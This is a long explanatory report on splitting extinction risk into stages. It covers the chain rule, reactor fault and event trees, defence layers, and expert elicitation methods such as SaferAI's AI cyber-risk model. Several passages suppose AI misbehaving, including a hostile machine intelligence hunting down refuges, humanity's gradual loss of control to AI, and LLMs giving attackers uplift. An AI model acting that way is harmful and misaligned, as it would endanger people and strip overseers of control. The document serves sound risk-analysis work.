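# Splitting the timeline of extinction risk into stages, and when it changes priorities

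## What dividing extinction risk into stages means

Researchers often treat human extinction as the end of a sequence in which something goes wrong, the damage spreads worldwide, and then either nobody survives or the survivors never recover. Dividing the risk into stages means giving each of these steps its own probability and asking what would make it less likely. Separate probabilities might help a government choose between safer laboratories and larger food stores, which a single figure for extinction risk does not.

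The phrase "splitting the timeline" also has an unrelated meaning. *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (Sempere, 2022) proposes letting quantum measurements decide significant events, so that parallel branches of history less often have the same outcome. The stages discussed here are successive periods, and the argument about them does not come from that post.

### Extinction and the disasters short of it

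Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. The philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe would be dying out early. "Extinction" in this literature nearly always means premature extinction.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a lasting dystopia. The estimated probability of existential catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as that of extinction alone.

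A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that people may survive and recover from. There is no agreed lower limit. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, reports one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, which is well above the first threshold but well below the second.

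A global catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. One group of climate modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, though other modellers expect much less smoke and a milder outcome. Even given the higher estimate, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly. Billions would still be alive, and whether they could feed themselves and rebuild is a separate question from how likely the war is.

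### The chain rule

In this report, a stage is one step on a path to extinction. Each stage has a conditional probability, which is the probability that it happens given that the earlier steps have happened. The conditional probability of an event B given an event A, written P(B | A), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that A happens.

The chain rule connects the stages to the total. For three events it reads:

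P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe of some type starts over the coming century. If it starts, there is a 10% chance that it becomes global. If it becomes global, there is a 5% chance that it kills everyone. The chance of extinction from this type of catastrophe is therefore 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Out of 10,000 possible versions of the century, the catastrophe starts in 2,000, becomes global in 200 of those, and kills everyone in 10 of those 200.

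The 5% in this example is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, given that one is already under way. The unconditional chance that a catastrophe kills everyone this century is 0.1%. Mixing conditional and unconditional figures can cause large errors. The unconditional chance of a global catastrophe here is 2%, and someone who multiplied the three unconditional figures (20%, 2% and 0.1%) would get 0.0004%, which is 250 times too low because it counts the early stages more than once.

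The chain rule is a theorem and doesn't require the stages to be independent, so it applies even when one stage affects the probability of another. A catastrophe that starts badly may well be more likely to spread, and the rule still holds as long as the probability of spreading takes the bad start into account. Independence matters only for replacing conditional probabilities with unconditional ones.

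### The argument for working by stages

If a path to extinction requires every one of its stages, preventing any one of them is enough to block that path.

Another part of the argument is that people can estimate and influence the stages separately. Suppose an engineered virus could escape from a laboratory. The laboratory's safety rules affect whether it escapes, early detection affects whether the outbreak spreads worldwide, and isolated, self-sufficient refuges affect whether anyone survives. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 Oxford paper by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, calls whatever can stop the process at a given stage a defence layer, and names the layers prevention, response and resilience.

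The separation is only approximate. One measure can help at several stages, or help at one and hurt at another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their calculation, but acknowledge that traffic restrictions that slow a pandemic, for example, might also slow research on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable.

If the stages are separable enough, the best place to act depends on how far a given effort can shift each of them. A stage's leverage is how much total risk falls for a given amount of effort spent on that stage. In the invented catastrophe, suppose one budget could be spent on any of the three stages. Spent on prevention, it could cut the chance that the catastrophe starts from 20% to 18%, which lowers the total risk from 0.1% to 0.09%. Spent on containing the damage, it could cut the middle figure from 10% to 4%, for a total of 0.04%. Spent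 on survival, it could cut the last figure from 5% to 4%, for a total of 0.08%. On these numbers, the budget should go to containment, even though the first stage has the highest probability.

Different numbers would favor a different stage. The argument is only that a stage's drama and probability are poor guides to where resources should go. For a large asteroid, the most probable stage is close to the worst place to put them. Once the asteroid has struck, the catastrophe is nearly certain to become global, and people could do little to stop that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore put resources into finding and deflecting asteroids beforehand, and into making sure food can be produced afterwards.

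### Where the method comes from

Engineers were breaking disasters into steps long before anyone did it for extinction. In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, the American plutonium works that General Electric ran for the government, proposed treating a reactor disaster as the end of a "chain of events". Analysts could examine each small malfunction or mistake in the chain separately, then combine the results. The company gave up on realistic figures eight months later. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the company's staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and the statisticians and engineers knew too little about each other's subjects.

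Fault trees and event trees eventually made the idea workable. The nuclear industry took over fault trees from the Minuteman missile programme, and businesses already used event trees under the name of decision trees. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used both in the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the first large-scale application of either.

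An event tree starts from one initiating event and runs forwards, branching at each point where something can go well or badly. In the team's simplified example, a large pipe breaks in the reactor's cooling system. What happens next depends on whether the station has electric power, then whether the emergency cooling works, then whether the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air works, and finally whether the containment building holds. Each of these four items can succeed or fail, which gives sixteen sequences. About half are impossible, because none of the other systems can run without electricity. The probability of any remaining sequence is the product of the probabilities along its branches.

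A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes. A reactor's safety systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for their controls. Losing either one disables them, so the analyst can nearly add the two probabilities. If each is 0.001, the chance of losing power is about 0.002. Alternating current is lost only if both the outside grid and the station's diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. The analyst continues down the tree to pumps and valves, which have failed often enough to provide statistics. This let Rasmussen's team estimate the chance of failure for whole systems that had never failed. By adding the probabilities of every sequence that ended with a melted core, the team estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

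The work changed opinions about where the danger was. Safety engineers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The NRC team found that small leaks mattered much more than people had thought, and that large breaks mattered less. In March 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant.

One accident is weak evidence for a method, and this one counts partly for and partly against it. The team had not listed the sequence of events at Three Mile Island, in which operators who had misread their instruments turned off pumps that they needed. The plant's design also differed from those the team had studied. Two months before the accident, the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's executive summary, after a panel led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the methods but concluded that the team had understated its uncertainties.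 Still, the ranking of the dangers seems to have held up better than the absolute numbers, and someone choosing where to act mostly needs the ranking.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to extinction. They write the probability that a given risk kills everyone as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. In reactor safety, this would be one path through an event tree. Reactor analysts can estimate failure rates from the records of pumps and valves, but there is no record of human extinctions from which to estimate e.

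### What the argument assumes

The product equals the probability of extinction only if every path to extinction passes through every stage. Some paths skip a stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a society that settles into a form that cannot adapt to new circumstances and dies out over hundreds or thousands of years, perhaps without any moment that anyone would call a global catastrophe. Work on stopping disasters from spreading would do little to prevent this kind of extinction.

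The estimate for each later stage must also actually assume that the earlier stages have happened. This is hard because the person making the estimate lives in a world where none of them has. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's example, a world devastated by nuclear war might not have the resources to divert an asteroid, so an estimate for that world shouldn't be based on today's capacity.

Reactor analysts encountered this problem in the mid-1960s, when a contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Government atomic energy officials did not believe the estimate, and Bartel reports that they traced the error to the difficulty of estimating failures that share a cause. Suppose a station loses power one time in 100, and each of its three safety systems, which all run on that power, breaks down one time in 10 for reasons of its own.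 Treating these failures as independent gives a one in 100,000 chance of losing power and all three systems. The true chance is at least one in 100, because losing power disables all three.

Finally, the analysis must include every important route, including alternative routes, which reach the same outcome without passing through one or more of the listed stages. If the analyst defines the routes so that they do not overlap, the total risk is the sum of the risks from each, and omitting one makes the total too low. The NRC team conceded that it could not prove its list complete, even though it was studying machines that people had designed and had twenty years of accident analysis to draw on. Completeness is even harder to achieve for some of the threats that worry extinction researchers. Jackson and colleagues doubt that the classical method suits advanced AI systems without heavy adaptation,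 because it assumes that analysts can identify in advance the ways a system could fail. Nor can analysts draw a tree for technologies that nobody has developed yet, which ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks are plausibly the greatest direct risk.

Overlooking a path to extinction also distorts comparisons between interventions. Suppose the path in the worked example contributes 0.1% to the risk of extinction, and a second path, which the analyst never thought of, contributes 0.3%. A programme that halves the risk from the first path would appear to halve the total risk, but would actually reduce it from 0.4% to 0.35%, a cut of one eighth.

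## Choosing the outcome, the period and the stages

Before estimating any probability, an analyst has to choose the final outcome, the period to cover, and where each stage ends. Each choice affects which interventions look worthwhile.

### The outcome

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people, though possibly still numerous and prosperous, have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it.

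The same global catastrophe could precede extinction, collapse or disempowerment, but the last stage would be different for each. For extinction, the analyst has to ask whether anyone survives, including submarine crews and isolated peoples. For collapse, the analyst has to ask whether survivors can rebuild enough to have a future, which need not mean restoring today's institutions. For disempowerment, the analyst has to ask whether people can still take back the decisions they have handed over. A stocked refuge might help a lot to prevent extinction and help somewhat with rebuilding, but it would do almost nothing about disempowerment.

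The death toll alone doesn't show which outcome has occurred. A catastrophe that killed 99.9999% of people would leave about 8,000 alive, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that extinction would then depend on whether the survivors could recover. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how likely it is. If collapse is often permanent, helping survivors rebuild is especially valuable, but if it rarely is, the main concern should be threats that could kill everyone in some other way.

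An analyst who cares about all three outcomes can't add their probabilities, because the outcomes overlap. Extinction, for example, also ends human influence. If each outcome had a 5% chance of following a catastrophe, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

### The period

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate the probability of extinction within a fixed period, such as the years to 2100. A fixed period is hard to apply to paths that take centuries. Suppose a war in 2090 destroys industrial society and the last survivors die in 2400. This path is left out if the outcome is extinction by 2100, but included if the outcome is a catastrophe that starts before 2100 and eventually leads to extinction. The second definition seems better for choosing what to do now, since the war is the part that people could still prevent.

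Every stage has to fit the question the analyst picks. For example, multiplying the chance that a catastrophe starts this century by the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone within ten years gives only the probability of a quick extinction. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failing to recover from a collapse by some date does not show that recovery is impossible, so an analysis that measures failure to recover by 2100 should report exactly that. Dividing the future into calendar periods is a separate technique, and none of this requires it.

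### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the timeline where people could intervene, into origin (how the damage starts), scaling (how it becomes global) and endgame (how it reaches everyone). The matching defence layers are prevention, response and resilience. Within each phase, they sort risks by how they get past that phase's defence, so every risk belongs to three classes, one for each phase.

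| Phase and defence layer | Class | How the risk gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (prevention) | Natural | Nobody causes it | Asteroid strike |
| | Unseen | A few people cause it without foreseeing the harm | New technology with an unknown danger |
| | Accident | A few people know the danger but do not intend the harm | Escape of an engineered pathogen |
| | Malicious | A few people intend the harm | Terrorists releasing a virus |
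| | Latent | Many people cause it without knowing | Burning fossil fuels before anyone understood the effect on climate |
| | Commons | Many people know about the harm and carry on | Failure to act together on global warming |
| | Conflict | Many people deliberately harm others | War |
| Scaling (response) | Large | The damage is global before anyone can react | Asteroid strike |
| | Leverage | One step, or very few, multiplies the damage enormously | Launch of nuclear weapons |
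| | Cascading | The damage grows through many moderate steps | Epidemic |
| Endgame (resilience) | Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people could be | Deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere |
| | Vector | People carry it with them | Pandemic with a long incubation period |
| | Agency | Someone deliberately tries to reach everybody | Hostile machine intelligence |
| | Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Many years without harvests |
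| | Capability | Society loses an ability it needs for long-term survival | Collapse without recovery |

("Leverage" in this table describes how damage grows and has nothing to do with the leverage of a stage.)

The classes suggest different remedies. Laboratory safety rules mainly reduce the chance that an engineered virus escapes by accident, while countering extremism reduces the chance that someone releases the same virus deliberately. A cascading risk usually gives people several chances to respond, and early responses help far more than late ones because the damage grows quickly. For example, an outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month. A leverage risk offers few chances, so a response has to aim at the point where the damage multiplies. In the endgame, an isolated refuge could protect people from a disease that travellers carry, but a hostile agent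 might anticipate the refuge and look for it.

Some of the boundaries are fuzzy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the line between "few" and "many" people somewhere around 100,000 or a million. They think the distinction is still useful because many plausible risks need far fewer people than that or far more. Climate change could be a latent risk or a commons risk, depending on how well people understand what they are doing.

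### Two nuclear wars

Two of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' examples involve nuclear war but follow different paths. In one, an early-warning system malfunctions, and a country launches its weapons because it wrongly believes it is about to be destroyed. The war causes a nuclear winter, which leads to extinction. This path's classes are accident, leverage and habitat.

In the other, a conventional war escalates until someone intentionally uses nuclear weapons. Either no nuclear winter follows or some people live through it, but civilisation never recovers. Eventually another catastrophe, which an advanced society could easily have avoided, kills the survivors. Here the classes are conflict, leverage and capability.

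The two scenarios have only the middle phase in common. More reliable warning systems would help against the false alarm but much less against the escalating war. Afterwards, people in a nuclear winter would need food that doesn't depend on sunlight, while survivors of the escalating war would need the knowledge and tools to rebuild. The choice of outcome also matters, because if the analysis is about irreversible collapse, the escalating war reaches the end of the sequence before the final catastrophe.

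Treating "nuclear war" as a single path can give the right total risk and still mislead someone choosing an intervention. In an example with invented numbers, across 10,000 possible versions of the century, false alarms cause 100 wars, of which 4 end in extinction, and escalation causes 300 wars, of which 2 do. An analyst who pools them would find 400 wars and 6 extinctions, a 1.5% chance of extinction per war. If better warning systems prevented half of the false-alarm wars, the analyst would then predict 350 wars and 5.25 extinctions. The true number would be 4, because false-alarm wars are more likely than average to end in extinction.

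Sienicki and Sienicki note that preventing mostly recoverable catastrophes would make the remaining ones look worse on average, even though the total risk had fallen. An analyst should therefore compare the total risk before and after an intervention, not just the last conditional probability.

### Other ways to cut

Stages can be premises in an argument as well as physical events. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about catastrophe from power-seeking AI, for example, has six premises. Other researchers divide risks into parts that don't follow one another in time.

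*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a scenario by the critical system it damages, how the damage spreads worldwide, and the failures to prevent or mitigate it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Critical systems range from the body's cells and organs to ecosystems, food supply and health care. Damage can spread through air and water, through things that copy themselves (such as viruses and computer worms), or through human-built networks such as air travel. The failures range from one person's poor judgement of a risk to weak international monitoring.

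In the false-alarm war, the critical system is the food supply and the damage spreads through the atmosphere. Described this way, the war resembles an asteroid strike or a volcanic super-eruption, since all three could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Someone who studied only the causes of nuclear war might never think about alternative foods. Avin and colleagues suggest that such foods may deserve more attention because they could help against several threats, though they add that priority also depends on probability, effectiveness and cost.

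Looking at failures separately also distinguishes scenarios that otherwise seem identical. A pandemic that follows underspending on veterinary surveillance calls for different policies from one that begins in a laboratory. But the approach is incomplete for extinction, because Avin and colleagues study disasters that could kill a large part of the population and have no separate category for what would stop the remaining people from surviving.

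In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) express existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability. For example, an earthquake (hazard) becomes a risk where buildings or institutions are in an earthquake zone (exposure) and could fail if an earthquake struck (vulnerability).

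The formula works better as a checklist. It multiplies its factors, but it is not the chain rule, because the factors exist at the same time and none is a probability that assumes another has happened. Liu and colleagues further divide vulnerabilities by origin. Some come with being human, such as needing food and air. Others result from omission (nobody has built an asteroid defence), negligence (much of the world depends on a few uniform staple crops) or intention.

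The last of these changes how we see the false-alarm war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it an accident, but Liu and colleagues argue that the United States knowingly accepts some danger of such an accident because keeping its missiles ready to launch on warning strengthens deterrence. Repairing a faulty sensor would leave that policy in place, and only a government can decide to change it.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a hazard that could kill everyone is sufficient but not necessary for an existential outcome. A minor shock might bring down an already fragile society. If so, an analyst who starts by listing enormous disasters could miss some of the danger.

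### Harm without a single catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops this objection for AI. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

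Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments absorbed in crises at home fail to coordinate a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

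The stages fit even this scenario because it still contains a catastrophe. The attack starts it, the blackouts and crashes make it global, and the failure to recover completes it. The accumulated damage affects the conditional probabilities, because a shock that a healthy society would survive might destroy a weakened one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call this weakening an underlying risk factor. It also affects what prevention should target, since if any of a dozen shocks could bring the society down, repairing the weakness achieves much more than stopping one cyberattack.

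The scenario is less convincing about why a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect damage to spread quickly, but it doesn't explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

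Another objection is that nobody could track so many small interactions. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, in which bodies in different sectors share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. Decisive risks would need more centralised control, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. It is not yet known where the critical thresholds lie.

Some harms may have no trigger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each of six AI risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence. This works well for a biological attack, where the hazard is a capable AI model, the event is the release of the weapon, and the consequence is mass death. Environmental damage from data centres fits badly because it builds up continuously, and Chin says that no single event triggers it. For the gradual loss of control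 over AI, Chin gives the displacement of human labour as the event, but that is a long process.

### Adding a term for the other routes

Sienicki and Sienicki's answer is to keep the calculation that goes through a catastrophe and add a term for everything that bypasses it:

P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E ∩ Cᶜ)

- E is the event that at least one of the three permanent outcomes occurs, and P(E) is its probability.
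- C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. The analyst has to define it precisely.
- p_cat is the probability of C.
- Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes, given that C has happened. So 1 − Q_cat is the probability of at least one of them, given C.
- Cᶜ means that C does not happen, and ∩ means "and". P(E ∩ Cᶜ) is therefore the probability of reaching a permanent outcome without the catastrophe.

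In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' notation, p_cat corresponds roughly to c × g, the chance that a global catastrophe happens. The factor 1 − Q_cat corresponds to e, but covers all three outcomes, not only extinction. The final term is new, and would include people gradually handing decisions to automated systems until they could no longer take them back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening, that if it happened people would have a 95% chance of avoiding all three outcomes, and that the other routes contribute 0.3%. The total is 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.003 = 0.005, or 0.5%. Suppose a programme then halves the chance of catastrophe by handing more infrastructure to AI, but raises the other routes' contribution to 0.5% because people become more dependent on AI. The catastrophe term falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, so the programme would look beneficial in an analysis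 with only that term, but the total rises from 0.5% to 0.6%.

The formula is true by definition, so it doesn't show that gradual disempowerment is likely, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers on it. It also doesn't show that a catastrophe caused the outcome. If a cyberattack killed millions in 2040 and people lost control of AI in 2090 for unrelated reasons, the sequence would count in the first term, even though preventing the attack wouldn't have prevented the loss of control.

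The final term is also not divided into stages, so it gives no guidance on where to act. To apply the method there, an analyst would have to divide that route too, perhaps into three stages: institutions delegate important decisions, people lose the ability to manage without the systems, and every realistic means of reversing the arrangement disappears.

### Testing a set of stages

Before estimating the stages, an analyst can check whether the outcome requires each one. In one possible path, an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory, spreads worldwide and kills everyone. A deadly pandemic doesn't require the escape, because terrorists could release a virus on purpose or one could arise naturally. The analyst can widen the stage to "a dangerous virus starts to spread", or keep the escape and list the alternative routes separately. The wider stage covers more origins but hides that laboratory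 rules help with only some of them.

People should also be able to tell when one stage has ended and another has begun. An analyst can make "the catastrophe becomes global" usable by defining it as, say, the death of a tenth of the world's population. For "society loses its resilience", someone would first have to decide what to measure. Disempowerment is especially difficult to define in this way. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human influence as a value between 0 and 1, but they offer no way to measure it and no threshold. A practical substitute might be testing whether staff can still run a power grid with its automated systems switched off, though passing would only show that people could take back control of that grid.

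Splitting a path into two stages is most useful for choosing between interventions when different actions affect each stage. Chin's path for a biological attack meets this condition well, since restricting AI design tools comes early and preparing for a pandemic comes late. For a sudden loss of control to a superintelligent AI, Chin places the measures mainly before anyone builds the system, so dividing the aftermath into five steps might improve the estimate but would hardly change what anyone did. If one measure affects two stages, the analyst can merge the stages, or keep them separate, change both probabilities and recalculate the product of all the stage probabilities.

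## Estimating the probability of each stage

An analyst can estimate the probability of each stage by counting past events, setting an upper limit if no such event has ever happened, modelling the physical process, or asking experts. Records and models cover the early stages best, while estimates for the last stage usually rely on expert judgement alone.

### Counts, limits and physical models

Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four in about 125 years is roughly 3% a year, and if that rate continues, the chance of another within ten years is a bit more than one in four. With only four events, the true rate could easily be half or double this. The rate may also have changed, since people travel more than they did in 1918 but also have vaccines.

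Forecasters call a historical frequency like this a base rate, and people tend to forget base rates once they have heard a story. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people read about a man supposedly picked from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. The description contained nothing useful about his job. Readers put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whether the group had 70 engineers or 30. Without a description, people used the group's proportions correctly. A vivid catastrophe scenario could have the same effect, so it makes sense to write down the base rate first.

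If an event has never happened, we can still estimate an upper limit on its yearly probability. If that probability is p, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher p would make the event's absence surprising. The world has had at least two nuclear powers since 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in those 77 years, which suggests a yearly probability below about 4%. This limit rules out very little, since 4% a year is about a one-in-three chance per decade.

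*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, which suggests a yearly chance of extinction below one in 100,000. This limit covers only dangers that existed throughout that time, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Our survival is also weaker evidence for the limit than it seems, because nobody would be around to record the result if humans had gone extinct.

Physical models can sometimes replace the missing history. Astronomers can calculate whether a known asteroid will hit the Earth without a record of past impacts. Modellers of nuclear winter use the amount of smoke to estimate the loss of sunlight, then the effects on temperature and harvests. They disagree about the amount of smoke, so their estimates of the number of deaths differ too. Even a perfect climate model couldn't predict whether hungry countries would share food or fight over it.

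### Why the last stages are hardest

An analyst can use records of laboratory accidents to estimate the probability that an engineered virus escapes, and data from past epidemics to estimate how far it would spread. There are no records of a disease killing everyone, and the virologists who know most about the virus may know little about whether people in an isolated refuge could grow enough food to survive.

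Without records, the wording of a question can greatly change the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites an extreme case in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the size of existential risks from AI. Answers to different versions of the question differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between 10% and one in 10 million. People gave much lower estimates when they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events. These people were not experts, but the survey found substantial framing effects among AI researchers too.

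The largest set of careful estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests). According to a summary by Hadshar and the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

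Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough estimate of the last stage. The superforecasters' figures imply an 18% chance of extinction given a catastrophe, and the experts' figures imply 25%. The two groups seem to disagree much more about whether a catastrophe will happen than about what would follow. Dividing medians is crude, though, and agreement between the groups doesn't show that either has evidence for its estimate.

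### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a six-step procedure for combining expert judgement with whatever data exist. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published the paper, and its staff have tested the procedure in depth only on cyberattacks in which people use large language models (LLMs), where its estimates are in dollars, not deaths. But estimating extinction risk is a similar task, because the analyst also has to quantify a chain of events, some of which have few records.

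The analyst begins by choosing scenarios. A cyberattack scenario combines an actor, a target and a type of attack, and standard lists of these give 560 combinations. The analyst drops the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence system, then keeps a small set of scenarios that resemble common past attacks or show different ways LLMs could help attackers.

The second step is to break each scenario into parameters: how many actors try the attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. In an invented example, if 50 groups each made four attempts a year, and 10% of attempts succeeded and did $1 million of damage each, the total damage would be $20 million a year. The analyst then uses the chain rule to split the chance of success into a probability for each tactic the attacker needs.

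Small steps are easier to think about and show where an attack is likely to fail, but an attack can be divided too finely. Experts who estimate the steps separately may be picturing different attacks, and the product of their estimates may then describe no attack that could really happen. A list of specific steps will also miss some ways to succeed. Murray and colleagues stop dividing when an expert can estimate a step. They also leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

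In the third step, the analyst estimates a baseline, the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. The estimate relies heavily on base rates, case studies and incident reports, and an outside expert reviews the results. To see whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the SaferAI team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, with matching explanations, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and someone who can spot a false number may still accept an honest estimate that is wrong. Loss of control to an AI system has no such baseline, because it couldn't happen without AI.

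The fourth step is to choose indicators of what AI changes, because there are too few incident reports to measure this directly. At present these are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the step being assessed, is widely respected, and is hard enough that the best models still fail much of it. The analyst will therefore have to replace the indicators as models improve. Within each benchmark, the analyst ranks the tasks by difficulty.

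The fifth step is to estimate uplift, meaning how much AI changes each parameter. Experts imagine an LLM that reliably solves one benchmark task and anything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that LLM would be to develop a certain type of malware. The analyst collects estimates for about five levels of difficulty and interpolates between them.

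The experts answer through a modified Delphi procedure, in which they make estimates, find out what the others think, and revise. Murray and colleagues use a version called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first makes an estimate alone, which keeps the most confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point. The group then discusses the estimates, and each expert can revise theirs without having to agree with the others. Finally, the analyst combines the revised figures.

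For each parameter, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, which together form a three-point estimate. The expert also states how likely the true value is to fall within that range. For example, an expert might give a range of 2% to 15% and a best guess of 5%, with 80% confidence in the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts also do practice exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning.

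All this takes up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, from people who understand both AI and the relevant field. The SaferAI team has therefore tried using LLMs as substitutes, prompting one to answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists and averaging the answers. The results closely followed the estimates of one of two groups of human experts. In another comparison, the simulated specialists were much more doubtful than the humans about whether an LLM that had mastered one hacking benchmark would be useful to real attackers.

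The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst turns each three-point estimate into a probability distribution. A computer then draws a random value for each parameter from its distribution, calculates the total risk, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

Correlation between the uncertainties can change even the average. Suppose two stages each have a probability of either 1% or 10%, and both values seem equally likely. If the uncertainties are independent, the product has a 25% chance of being 0.01%, a 50% chance of being 0.1% and a 25% chance of being 1%, so it averages about 0.3%. If the stages are either both at 1% or both at 10%, the product is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, so it averages about 0.5%. Murray and colleagues preserve some of this correlation by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert, which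 avoids combining one expert's pessimism with another's optimism.

### Limits and validation

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. These risks include the gradual weakening of society in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. They believe the method would work for biological weapons and loss of control, but say this needs more testing.

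Several of the other limits they list are especially serious for extinction. Their three-point estimates cover uncertainty about the average outcome, so these probably understate risks in which a few extreme cases cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling such cases separately. Their scenarios favour attacks that have happened before, which is reasonable for the next 12 months but would be a poor basis for a forecast to 2100. The calculation also doesn't account for routes to success that the analyst left out.

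Testing the results is harder still. A September 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues on a workshop of 22 experts describes validation as among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past events, as an insurer can with a flood model, because no such catastrophe has happened and there are few good records of near misses. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources disagree about the damage and often don't record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to find out what they could have done without it.

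The workshop's participants suggested some partial checks. An analyst can vary one parameter to see whether the result changes much, or check whether the same parameters matter most when different people supply the inputs. A risk model could pass both checks and still be wrong. Experiments provide better evidence, but only about one step at a time. For instance, researchers can measure how much better novice hackers do at a challenge with help from an AI model, and compare the result with the risk model's estimate for that step.

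Participants also doubted that more detail would help while the data are so poor. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume no links. Since any model covers only some of the possible scenarios, its total may be best read as a lower bound. This is a bigger problem for showing that a system is safe than for choosing between interventions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models could disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the interventions in the same order.

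### Does judging in parts help?

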